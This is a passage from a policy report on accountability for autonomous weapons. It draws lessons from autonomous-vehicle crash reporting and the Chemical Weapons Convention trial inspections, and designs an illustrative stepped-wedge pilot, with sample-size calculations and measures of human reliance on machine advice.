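| What triggers a report | Events such as an air bag going off, without any finding of fault | Similar events would work, such as a strike outside the authorised area |
| Deadline | Five days for serious crashes | Feasible, with more time for units in combat |
| Near misses | Not required | Included in the Senate committee's draft |
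| Amount of use | Not required | The army could count engagements |
| Recordings | The car usually survives | A munition usually destroys its own |
| Publication | Monthly, with redactions | Much of it would be secret |
| Outside witnesses | Police, firefighters, passers-by, reporters | Few that the army can reach |
| Power to stop use | A state agency can suspend a permit | Belongs to the army's own superiors |

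The most useful rule to copy may be the one that starts the reporting deadline when a company hears an allegation. An army that adopted it would have to open a report as soon as a charity or newspaper claimed that a drone had killed a civilian, and could later add that the claim was false. American officials rejected some claims of this kind in Iraq and Syria without enough checking. Under this rule, such claims would at least remain in the database, where an evaluator could review a sample.

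An army can supply the missing denominator more easily than NHTSA can, because it knows how many munitions it has launched. But it would face the same problem with sensors. If a munition transmits video until it explodes, its own side will see many of its mistakes. One without a radio link, like the drone in Zaporizhzhia, may hit the wrong building without its own side finding out, and would then have a lower recorded incident rate. An evaluator should compare incident rates only between weapons that send back similar information, or use outside evidence such as satellite images to check a random sample of each weapon's engagements.

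Independent witnesses are much harder to replace. Cruise could not control what the city's police and firefighters knew, and the woman survived. After a strike behind enemy lines, the people who saw it may be dead, unreachable or afraid to talk, and the enemy's officials have reasons to exaggerate. An army could partly compensate by sending launch records and any video to two separate bodies on the first day, before anyone writes a summary. That would make it harder to leave something out of the summary, but the records and video would not show what happened on the ground after the last image.

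The DMV did not build Cruise's cars, employ its engineers or need its taxis, so it lost little by suspending the permit. A general who grounds a munition in wartime may leave troops without a weapon they depend on, and answers to the same superiors as the unit that made the mistake. The ministry's internal inspectors are more independent, but officials can refuse them access, as Pentagon officials did over the civilian harm reforms. Congress is outside the chain of command but could hardly cut off a weapon's funding in 22 days.

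## Trial inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

American regulators could check Cruise's crash report against a video, but governments that want to check on one another's armed forces seldom have such evidence, and all of them have military secrets to protect. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, faced both problems. From the late 1980s, governments tested the draft inspection rules at their own chemical plants and military sites and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. In November 2026, states gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, which leaves time for similar trials.

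### How the trials began

The negotiators worked at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 40 states that decides by consensus. Western governments wanted international inspectors to visit chemical plants and military sites, while the Soviet Union and its allies preferred to let each state police itself. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the online edition of a guide the UN's disarmament research institute produced during the talks, dates the change in the Soviet position to 1987. After that, negotiators could turn to practical questions, such as how many inspectors to send and what a company may hide from them.

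The draft treaty provided for two main kinds of inspection. Routine inspections would check that plants handling certain chemicals were doing what their owners had declared. Challenge inspections would let a state that suspected another of cheating demand a check of a site there.

In 1988 the negotiators decided to test the routine procedures through voluntary trials. In a national trial, a government inspected a site in its own country, with its own experts acting as international inspectors. Several governments later tested challenge inspections in the same way.

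The Conference on Disarmament (1990) listed 17 trial reports from 12 countries among that year's documents. These countries included Egypt, India, Yugoslavia, both German states and the Soviet Union, which reported a trial at a military site. Australia (1989) had already submitted a report, a later Conference on Disarmament list adds one from Iran, and the United States had held two trials by late 1991, so at least 15 countries took part. There were more inspections than reports, because Britain described several in a single paper.

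### A West German trial from questionnaire to report

A West German trial in early 1989 took place at a plant inside a large chemical complex. The plant made about 30 products, including a simple compound used in medicines, pigments and resins. The compound was on the draft treaty's schedule 2, a list of chemicals that have civilian uses but could also help to make weapons. The report, which the Conference on Disarmament (1989) published, describes these steps:

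1. **Questionnaire.** Government experts played the international inspectorate and sent the company questions taken from the draft treaty. The company declared what it made and how.
2. **First visit, 24 January.** The inspectors toured the plant and agreed with its managers which parts they would inspect and where they could take samples. They could read papers on quantities, but these would stay under lock and key at the plant. They would not see the temperatures, pressures and additives used in production, which were valuable to competitors and unnecessary for the check.
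3. **Inspection, 9 February.** Five inspectors did the work in one day. They chose the samples and watched technicians analyse them in three laboratories. They also had a mixture of the samples tested for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur and chlorine, which many chemical weapons contain and this mixture should not have contained.
4. **Paper trail.** The inspectors compared the company's declared quantities with receipts for raw material, storage papers, weight cards and sales lists. The company covered the names of its supplier and customers but left the countries of destination visible.
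5. **Report.** The quantities matched within the technical margin of error, and the tests found none of the most dangerous chemicals. West Germany's report in Geneva is dated 7 April, about ten weeks after the first visit.

West Germany called the trial a success but acknowledged its limits. The company's records were convincing because a large company's documents depend on one another, so a false figure in one would conflict with figures in others. A small firm's records would be less convincing. The company could also have made a banned substance in another part of the complex, outside the area the inspectors had agreed to visit. A team that arrived at short notice, without knowing the plant, would have needed more than a day.

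The plant was also presumably obeying the rules, so the trial showed that inspectors could confirm accurate figures, but not that they could catch false ones. France addressed this in its own trial in March 1989, when a plant's managers deliberately diverted a small amount of an intermediate chemical and the inspectors noticed. That single detection is some evidence that inspectors can catch violations, but weak evidence of how often they would.

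The French trial also revealed practical problems that nobody could have found by reading the draft. The exercise took seven days, and supervisors put in the equivalent of three months of a plant manager's work. The plant's laboratory was too busy to analyse samples in time, so the inspectors took air samples instead and got the results after they had left.

### Managed access

Challenge inspections raised a harder problem, because a state might have to admit foreigners to its most secret sites. Britain was the first country to practise them. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, the Ministry of Defence completed six practice inspections at government sites in two years.

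In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British negotiators, explains how the early trial inspections went wrong. Inspectors had to fight for every bit of access. If they got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded to see more.

The British hosts responded by letting the inspectors choose which areas to inspect. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, inspectors could enter any 20% of the bunkers they could see. Staff first covered the sensitive parts of whatever was inside, while the inspectors made sure nobody carried anything out. At a site that made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them.

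Cooper argued that this free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of the zones, but that is too strong if the hidden stock is small. Inspectors who picked eight of 40 zones at random would enter a single guilty zone only 20% of the time. If five zones held chemical weapons, they would enter at least one about 69% of the time. The method is therefore much better at finding a large stockpile than a few shells, although a government might be unwilling to accept even a 20% risk of exposure.

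Letting inspectors choose at random is one form of managed access, in which the host hides its secrets but still lets inspectors check what they came to check. Kohen, Rivers and Gilbert, in *Managed Access*, trace the term's use in arms control to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hosts can also lock away papers, log off computers, or use X-rays and ultrasound to show that a munition contains no chemicals. According to Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the British trials suggested that some access was possible in even the most sensitive building. They also showed that hosts could be too helpful, which made inspectors suspect they were being led away from something.

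### What the trials changed in the treaty

The final treaty's Verification Annex lists the British technique, random selective access, among the measures a host may use to protect secrets, along with covering equipment and logging off computers. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) shows that managed access was in the draft by then and links the British proposal to the trial results.

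The trials' influence elsewhere is less certain. In 1989 the negotiators reviewed the trial reports and added an annex on confidential information to the draft. But France had proposed that annex before it reported on its own trial, so the trial may only have confirmed what French officials already thought. The draft also already provided for a first visit to each plant and a written agreement with it. The West German and French trials gave negotiators reasons to keep both provisions, and Greco adds that the chemical industry strongly supported the agreements.

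The trials did little to settle political disputes. UNIDIR records progress in 1989 on technical annexes, but no significant progress on challenge inspections or the other main disagreements. In 1991 Britain joined Australia, Japan and the United States in proposing that inspectors should need the host's approval for the boundary of any site they inspected. Britain did so even though it had already shown that inspectors could enter nuclear weapons sites without learning their secrets.

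The final treaty allows challenge inspections at any facility, declared or not. Once a state requests one, the treaty organisation's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote.

### What the trials did not predict

The convention took effect in April 1997, and routine inspections soon became normal. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* reported that inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries by mid-June 1999.

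Tucker found that no state had asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, and the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, recorded no requests in 2018 either (OPCW, 2019). The trials had tested what would happen after a request, but not whether any government would make one. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty but never asked for an inspection. Tucker suggests several reasons why states may be reluctant, including the risk of exposing intelligence sources and the fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

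States have usually dealt with problems more quietly. A later UNIDIR study of compliance (2023) describes responses ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance. The unused power may still deter cheating, although Tucker reports a concern that it would lose credibility if it were never used.

A rule that requires states to investigate autonomous weapons incidents at another state's request could also go unused. An inquiry that starts automatically after every incident does not depend on one government being willing to accuse another.

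The trials also gave a poor idea of how hosts would behave. Smithson describes an early inspection in the United States to which the inspectors brought the wrong plug adapter. American officials refused to lend them one or let them buy one nearby, because a new adapter would not be approved equipment. On another occasion, officials turned equipment away because the inspectors called its seals by a different name from the one on the approved list. In a national trial, the hosts and inspectors work for the same government and usually want the exercise to succeed, so the hosts have little reason to be this obstructive.

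Domestic delays caused more serious trouble. The West German and French trials each started with a declaration from a cooperative company, but the United States still had not declared its chemical industry more than two years after the convention took effect. Congress was slow to pass the necessary law, and government agencies then argued about who would do what. France, Germany, Italy and China threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the United States declared its industry.

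### The UN talks in November 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The legal news service JURIST reports that states instead gave their group of experts a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

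Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. The conference works by consensus, so either country could block the proposal alone (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

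The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both views are reasonable, because the experts are now allowed to draft an instrument rather than only discuss one, but the two states that objected most can object again in 2028.

The experts' 2026 text contains less on accountability than earlier drafts did because, according to Human Rights Watch, negotiators deleted the references to design, development and traceability. Of these, traceability is the most useful for a trial because it is the easiest to turn into a duty that inspectors can check.

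### A national trial of a traceability duty

A state can hold a trial at home without a consensus in Geneva. The seven states could start in 2027, much as Britain practised challenge inspections before others did. They would have to write their own rule on traceability, since the text no longer mentions it. The draft might require a launch record for every engagement, showing who authorised and activated the weapon, the area and target types they set, and the software version.

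An army could test this duty during an exercise in which loitering munitions with dummy warheads carry out 200 engagements. Before the inspectors arrive, the organisers would alter ten of the records, for example by replacing the name of the authorising officer or enlarging the search area. This copies the French idea of planting a problem. The inspectors would know that some records might be false, but not how many.

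The unit could protect its secrets through managed access. Inspectors would choose any 40 of the 200 records, and the unit would cover map coordinates and sensor images that the inspectors did not need. A random choice of 40 would include at least one of the ten altered records about 90% of the time. The trial would test whether the inspectors then noticed the alteration.

The army could keep its software secret too. It would deposit a digital fingerprint of each approved version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could compare that fingerprint with the one from the software in a munition without reading the program.

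The organisers would report how many engagements the inspectors traced to named people, how many alterations they found, how many hours the work took and whether any secrets leaked. If the organisers held the exercise in autumn 2027 and took no longer than West Germany did, negotiators would have the results in early 2028, with time to change the draft.

Inviting inspectors from another country would make the trial more realistic than most of the 1980s trials. An American or Russian observer would be even better, though either government might refuse. An exercise in Austria or New Zealand could show that the records are practical in peacetime, but one in Ukraine could show far more about whether soldiers can keep them under fire.

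Such a trial would help test some of the objections raised in Geneva. If a government feared that traceability would expose military secrets or overload its troops, the trial would provide evidence either way. It could also test part of Russia's argument if inspectors first tried to trace engagements using only the records that the army already keeps. If they succeeded nearly every time, the case for a new duty would be weaker. But a trial would probably not change the mind of a government that opposes binding rules on principle. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union accepted inspections before the trials took place. Nor can a trial show what form the instrument should take.

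A national trial would also be much narrower than a regulatory pilot. It can show that soldiers are able to follow a rule and that inspectors can check whether they do. It lasts weeks and has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the rule makes commanders more careful or leads to anyone being tried.

### Where a weapon differs from a chemical plant

Inspectors who have doubts about a chemical plant can return to examine its tanks and pipes, and the papers that the last team locked away. Earlier production can leave traces in the equipment, and East Germany submitted a paper in 1990 on how inspectors could use them. A loitering munition, however, destroys itself, usually along with its sensor data, and the army may have changed the software in the remaining munitions by the next morning. Keeping a copy of every software version would help, but investigators could not reproduce the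 munition's decision without the sensor data.

An exercise would also make the records look more reliable than they are. On a training range, the organisers have cameras and know what each munition hit, so they can tell when a record is wrong. After a strike behind enemy lines, inspectors could find the launch record complete and consistent and still not learn that the munition had hit a house.

Much of the evidence in the West German trial came from commercial records that suppliers and customers could contradict, whereas an army writes most of its own records. Inspectors could still compare quantities. If a manufacturer has delivered 500 munitions and 280 are still in storage, the army should be able to account for the other 220. This check would reveal missing records, but it would not detect false ones.

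Managed access may be harder to apply to autonomous weapons. It worked at the British nuclear sites because inspectors could check the fact in question without learning the secret. An inspector can see that a covered object is too small to hold chemical weapons without learning what it is. An inspector can also confirm who authorised an attack without learning how the munition finds its targets. But if the munition has destroyed a farm truck, checking whether the army had good reason to trust its software to tell trucks from rocket launchers may require details of how the software recognises a launcher. An enemy could use those details to disguise one. States are therefore likely to accept checks on the human decisions before a launch more readily than checks on the software's choice of target.

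## Choosing the rule, the comparison and the measures

Of the eight cases, only the police camera trials used a lottery to decide who had to follow a rule and then measured what those people did. Most of the others had no comparison group.

| Case | Rule | Scope | Comparison group | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia strike | Existing laws of war | One strike | None | Whether a court held anyone responsible | Nobody after five months |
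| Pentagon review | Senior approval before development and before use | Whole department | None | None for incidents | Numbers of approvals and waivers unpublished |
| Ethics guidelines | Worksheets and checklists | 11 American companies in 2022, one imagined Australian system | None | Hours of work and quality of answers | Many practical faults found, no evidence on accountability |
| Civilian harm reforms | One procedure for assessing reports of harm | All commands | None | Planned actions completed | Mostly complete on paper, then cut |
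| Sandboxes | Supervised tests, some with relaxed rules | 41 British firms in the first year | Firms that had not yet entered | Capital raised | About 15% more capital, little evidence of better regulation |
| Body cameras | Duty to film encounters | 2,224 officers in Washington | Officers without cameras, chosen by lottery | Force and complaints | No detectable effect |
| Crash reporting | Duty to report crashes within days | 106 named companies | None | Number of reports | One company lost its permit, effect on safety unknown |
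| Trial inspections | Draft treaty procedures | Volunteer sites in at least 15 countries | None | Whether inspectors could confirm declarations | Workable procedures, but no challenge inspections in the treaty's first five years |

A ministry could most easily arrange a comparison like Washington's for weapons that stay in one place.

### An illustrative pilot at fixed bases

Suppose a defence ministry picks 12 bases with autonomous counter-drone systems. In automatic mode, each system detects small drones, decides which are hostile and shoots them down unless an operator stops it. Directive 3000.09 would often exempt such a system from senior review if it were American, so a rule that applies after activation would add more here than for a weapon that senior officials had already examined.

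The Pentagon is preparing a real pilot in a similar setting for a different purpose. The War Department's *Site Selections Announced for Directed-Energy Counter-Drone Program* names five bases that a military task force chose in May 2026 to test lasers and high-powered microwaves against drones. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that service members will operate the weapons for a year while the department collects data on performance, cost and upkeep. The article does not list accountability among the measures or describe the weapons as autonomous.

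An autonomous system defending a base could still shoot down a friendly drone, fire at a light aircraft or drop debris on a road. The US military made the first of these mistakes in late February 2026, when it used a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to Customs and Border Protection (Fortune, 2026). Nobody reported that the laser was autonomous.

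The rule in the illustrative pilot has four parts:

1. A named commander answers for each activation. The system will not enter automatic mode until an officer enters a name, and the activation ends at the next change of shift. The officer must be able to explain why automatic mode was necessary, which area and types of target the settings allowed, and what checks there had been for friendly and civilian aircraft.
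2. The system keeps a protected record of each engagement. It stores the software version, the settings, the sensor data, the operator's screen and every command, and sends a copy to an office outside the base within an hour. Staff can read the record but cannot change or delete it.
3. Investigators at the base issue a preliminary finding within 72 hours of an incident or near miss. As with American crash reports, the clock starts when anyone at the base hears an allegation, even an unverified one. The finding may say that something is still unknown.
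4. Reviewers from outside the unit check every finding. They can question the commander, reopen the inquiry and refer the case to someone with the power to discipline.

Naming a commander for each activation is stricter than the HALO Act, which might let one general answer for a whole "class of engagements". It also fits how the weapon works, because in automatic mode a human may not make a separate decision for each drone.

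The 72-hour deadline is ambitious. In *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026), Cory Siskind, whose company sells drone-tracking software, said that staff at one American command used to plot drone detections from a spreadsheet, send them to an agency for two months of analysis and get back a slide presentation that was already out of date. Siskind has a product to sell, but if the description is roughly right, investigators could meet the deadline only with records that the system collects by itself. The deadline is still worth setting because the same system, with the same settings, may be back in automatic mode that night.

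The outside reviewers, who are the forum in Bovens's terms, would need access to more than the base's own files. After the Texas incident, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the Transportation, Homeland Security and Defense departments to investigate jointly, according to Reuters (2026). A military investigator could establish who fired the laser, but might need the border agency's records to find out why nobody had told the crew about the agency's drone.

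All four parts start together at each base, so the pilot would test them as a package. If findings improved, the ministry could not tell whether the records or the reviewers had caused the improvement. Testing each part separately would take many more bases than most armies have.

Bases that have not yet adopted the rule need the same measuring equipment as those that have, since better reporting alone can raise the amount of recorded harm. The ministry could install the automatic recorder everywhere on the first day but seal its data at bases without the rule, so that only the evaluators could open it. Local investigators there would keep using their current methods. If the evaluators found signs of a crime or a dangerous fault, they would have to unseal the data and alert the authorities, even if this weakened the comparison.

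### Staggering the start

All 12 bases begin under the old rules. After two months, two bases chosen by lottery adopt the new rule. Two more follow every two months until the last pair joins at the start of month 13, and the pilot ends after month 14. Medical researchers call this a stepped wedge trial. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* (Lee, Middleton and Mahar, 2024) gives the example of a British programme to improve care around emergency abdominal surgery, which reached 15 groups of hospitals one at a time, five weeks apart.

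The design suits an army that intends to apply the rule everywhere but has too few trainers to start at every base together. It also lets evaluators separate the rule's effect from changes that affect all bases at once, as the staggered arrival of police cameras did in Chicago. In months 7 and 8, for instance, six bases have the rule and six do not. Assigning whole bases limits the spillover that complicated the police trials, although officers who transfer between bases will take their habits with them.

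The main danger is mistaking change over time for an effect of the rule, because most of the data without the rule come from early months and most of the data with it come from late ones. If investigators at every base improved by three percentage points every two months through practice alone, comparing all the results with the rule to all those without it would show an eight-point improvement even if the rule did nothing. Evaluators therefore have to compare bases within the same period, following Lee and colleagues' advice that the analysis must allow for time.

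Switching the rule on and off at each base would give more direct comparisons, but only if the rule's effects ended when the rule did. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Commanders who had learned to document their decisions might likewise keep doing so after the rule ended, which would benefit the army but make it harder to compare periods with and without the rule.

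Bases may also drop out or join late. Five bases were announced in May for the American laser and microwave pilot, but in August the task force's director gave reporters a list of four, one of them new. *The batched stepped wedge design* describes a way to handle this. Bases join in batches, each with its own staggered schedule, so a delay in one batch does not disrupt the others.

### Staged incidents with a known cause

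Real incidents make a poor test of investigators because they are rare and nobody knows the right answer to compare with the finding. A second opinion is of limited help, because analysts can disagree, and can both be wrong when they agree. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* checked how consistently analysts traced hospital errors to their causes. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was about 0.7 on the categories of causes but only 0.45 on how many root causes an event had.

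Organisers can supply the right answer by causing the incident themselves. For example:

1. The organisers ask a duty officer, in confidence, to enter the wrong boundary for the zone where friendly drones fly.
2. Three hours later, a friendly drone flies through the zone. The system is in training mode and cannot fire, while another system guards the base. It classifies the drone as hostile and records a simulated hit.
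3. A warning had been on the operator's screen for eight seconds, and the operator did not react.
4. Investigators have 72 hours to establish who decided what. The organisers keep a sealed account of what really happened.

A finding counts as complete only if it correctly answers five questions: who activated the system, who set the area and targets, what the operator saw and could have stopped, whether the system kept to its settings, and which decision or fault caused the hit. This goes further than planting false entries for inspectors to find, because investigators have to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Simpler experiments have already scored people against a known truth. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, raters judged the length of bars that the researchers had programmed, so the researchers knew the correct answers.

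The staged incidents should have different causes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) repeats a warning that people kept in the loop can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame when the system fails. If operator error caused every incident, investigators who always blamed the operator would score very well. Some incidents should therefore come from a software fault, some from bad settings and some from a combination of causes. Evaluators should also count wrong accusations separately, because naming an innocent officer is worse than admitting that the cause is unknown.

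The people who grade the findings should not know which bases have the rule. *The stepped wedge trial design*, a review of earlier trials with staggered starts, raises particular concern about outcomes judged by assessors who know who has received the new treatment. Graders could receive every finding on the same form, with the base's name removed.

Staged incidents make investigators look more effective than they would be in real cases, because less is at stake. An officer who entered the wrong boundary on instructions has nothing to fear from an interview, whereas one who did it by accident might lie, forget or ask for a lawyer. Investigators may also find it easier to name a colleague in an exercise than in a case that could end that colleague's career. The only check on this bias is the outside reviewers' work on real incidents, and there may be very few such incidents.

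### How many incidents the pilot needs

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for comparing two percentages:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share without the rule and p₂ is the share with it. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would wrongly report a difference one time in 20 if the rule had no effect. The value 0.84 gives the pilot 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of the assumed size four times out of five.

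Suppose investigators produce complete findings in half of staged incidents under the old rules, and the ministry hopes the new rules will raise this to 75%. The squared term is about 7.85 and the rest of the formula comes to 7, so each group needs about 55 incidents. *Statistical primer* uses a slightly different formula, which gives 58.

This number is manageable, but it is enough only if the rule brings a large improvement. If the rule raised complete findings from 50% to only 60%, each group would need about 385 incidents. Nobody has published how often military investigators get such findings right, so the 50% is a guess that the ministry should replace with results from the first two months.

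The formula also treats every incident as independent, although 20 findings by the same few investigators will resemble one another. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if incidents at one base are no more alike than incidents at different bases. With 20 incidents per base and a correlation of 0.05, the pilot needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many, or about 108 per group. Fewer incidents at more bases would be more efficient:

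| Staged incidents per base | Multiplier | Incidents per group | Bases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 66 | 14 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 80 | 8 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 108 | 6 |
| 40 | 2.95 | 163 | 5 |

In the illustrative pilot, staging three incidents at each base every two months would make 252 incidents, 126 with the rule and 126 without. That is more than the 108 given by the formula, but the formula is for two separate groups of bases and does not allow for the staggered start. It also gives too low a number when there are so few bases. A statistician would have to simulate the actual schedule before the ministry settled on 12 bases.

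Wrongful harm is much harder to measure. If 2% of engagements are harmful and the rule halves that to 1%, the same formula requires about 2,300 engagements per group, or 4,600 in total, before any allowance for clustering. Siskind told Vincent that, according to the head of US Northern Command, drones intrude at American military installations once or twice a day. Even if every intrusion led to an engagement, reaching 4,600 would take between six and 13 years. It would take longer in practice, because most intrusions presumably end without a shot and a pilot at 12 bases would cover only some of them.

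With 300 engagements per group, an evaluator would expect about six harmful ones without the rule and three with it, and the test would detect the difference only about one time in six. A ministry that chose harm as its main measure would probably find no clear effect, and might drop a useful rule. A ministry should instead make complete findings in staged incidents its main measure, and say so before the pilot starts. It should still publish the harm figures, along with the total number of engagements, which crash reports usually lack, so that later pilots can add to them.

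### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Even a complete finding may reveal nothing about whether anyone exercised judgement. An operator who watches the screen and lets every attack proceed may be satisfied that the system is right, or may have stopped thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias, which is excessive reliance on a machine, persists with new AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Making a commander answerable might therefore change how operators treat the machine, and the pilot could test whether it does.

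*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment, run in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each of 236 cadets saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

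On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. That is encouraging, but military training may not explain the difference, because the cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI than the public and took part three years later.

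Both groups also "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the article treats as a sign of distrust in algorithms. The figure is probably much too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easy pictures that should have come with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right at first and kept that answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

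Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Operators at a base will also act on what their superiors have told them about a system's reliability, so the engagement record should include their latest briefing.

The experiment did not test the mistake that matters most for an autonomous weapon, which is a supervising operator letting a bad attack happen by doing nothing. The cadets had to change their answer to follow bad advice, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test failures to act without a prompt.

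Older results vary widely with the task, so a base needs to test its own operators on its own screens. In the 2020 experiment *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, nobody working alone picked a certain suspect as the terrorist, but 35% of those who learned that an AI had chosen that suspect did. The participants had little other evidence.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these effects, distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). In a drill with simulated attacks, evaluators could measure over-reliance as the share of wrong attacks the operator allows, and under-reliance as the share of right ones the operator stops. The wrong attacks should be rare, because earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people over-rely more on a machine that is consistently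 accurate. A drill in which half the attacks were wrong would make operators look more alert than they are in normal operations.

### Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a single number for how much a person contributes to what a system does. It is the share of the uncertainty in the outcome that is left once the machine's output is known:

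responsibility = H(outcome, given the machine's output) ÷ H(outcome)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The score is 0 if the machine's output determines the outcome and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or not and leaves a person to authorise or abort the attack. They found that the human share is often low even when the person formally makes the final decision. This is a warning for governments that promise to keep a human in the loop. If the machine distinguishes targets far better than the operator, a sensible operator will nearly always agree with it and add little.

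The measure cannot tell judgement from noise, however. Suppose the machine labels half of all drones hostile, and a bored operator reverses 5% of its labels at random. Overall, the operator attacks half the drones, so the outcome has an entropy of one bit. For someone who knows the machine's label, the only uncertainty left is whether the operator reversed it:

−0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 = 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits

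The operator scores about 0.29 without using any judgement. If the machine labelled 90% of drones hostile, the same random reversals would give a score of 0.49.

The comparison is worse if the machine is wrong 5% of the time, equally often in each direction. Four operators could then get these results:

| What the operator does | Responsibility score | Wrong labels reversed | Correct labels reversed |
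|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Reverses 5% at random | 0.29 | 5% | 5% |
| Finds and reverses every wrong label | 0.29 | 100% | 0% |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The perfect operator and the bored one get the same score, and the coin-tosser scores better than both. The two right-hand columns distinguish the three, but an evaluator can fill them in only if they know which labels were wrong, as they would in a drill.

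Douer and Meyer did not design the measure to grade individuals. Their model assumes a rational operator who knows how good the machine is, and such a person would not reverse labels at random. Problems arise when an evaluator applies the formula to real decisions. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) did this in two laboratory experiments, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with how people behaved and how responsible they felt. But a higher score can go with worse decisions, because participants who were bad at the task relied too little on a machine that was better at it and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

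For a weapon that attacks with no human input after activation, the score is always 0, even though a commander chose the area, the targets and when to switch it on. The illustrative pilot could use the measure to compare designs and identify any that leave the operator almost nothing to contribute. The pilot should not set a minimum score, because operators could reach it by making random choices.

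### Strikes beyond communication range

If the ministry wanted to extend the rule to loitering munitions that hunt for vehicles far behind enemy lines, out of radio contact, success at all 12 bases would be weak evidence that the rule would work for those weapons.

At a base, an operator watches the system and can stop it, so investigators can ask what the operator saw and why the attack went ahead. Once a munition has lost contact, people have already made all their decisions and no operator can watch or stop the attack, so the drills on over-reliance would have no equivalent.

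The evidence also differs. A base's radar and computers survive an engagement, the wreckage usually falls on ground that the army controls, and aviation authorities may have their own records of the aircraft's path. After a distant strike, a finding issued within 72 hours of the first allegation might contain little more than the launch record.

Base commanders also activate the same system over the same ground every night and can learn its weaknesses. They mostly expect to hit machines with nobody inside. A commander who sends a munition over unfamiliar territory has to predict what will be there, including trucks that may be carrying civilians. Explaining the loss of a friendly drone may not prepare a commander to explain why they expected a road to be empty.

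The ministry could roughly estimate the difference by withholding the sensor data in a random half of the staged incidents. In those incidents, investigators would have only what was known before activation, as they would after a distant strike. If the share of complete findings fell from 75% to 30%, for example, the ministry would know how much the rule depends on evidence that distant strikes do not leave. Even 30% would overstate the share for distant strikes, because the investigators could still interview an operator who had watched the attack.

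A failure in the pilot would generalize to harder cases more readily than a success. If investigators could not establish who decided what even with full records, cooperative witnesses and accessible wreckage, the same rule would be very unlikely to do better for a munition that had flown beyond the horizon.

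## Legal responsibility and oversight while a pilot runs

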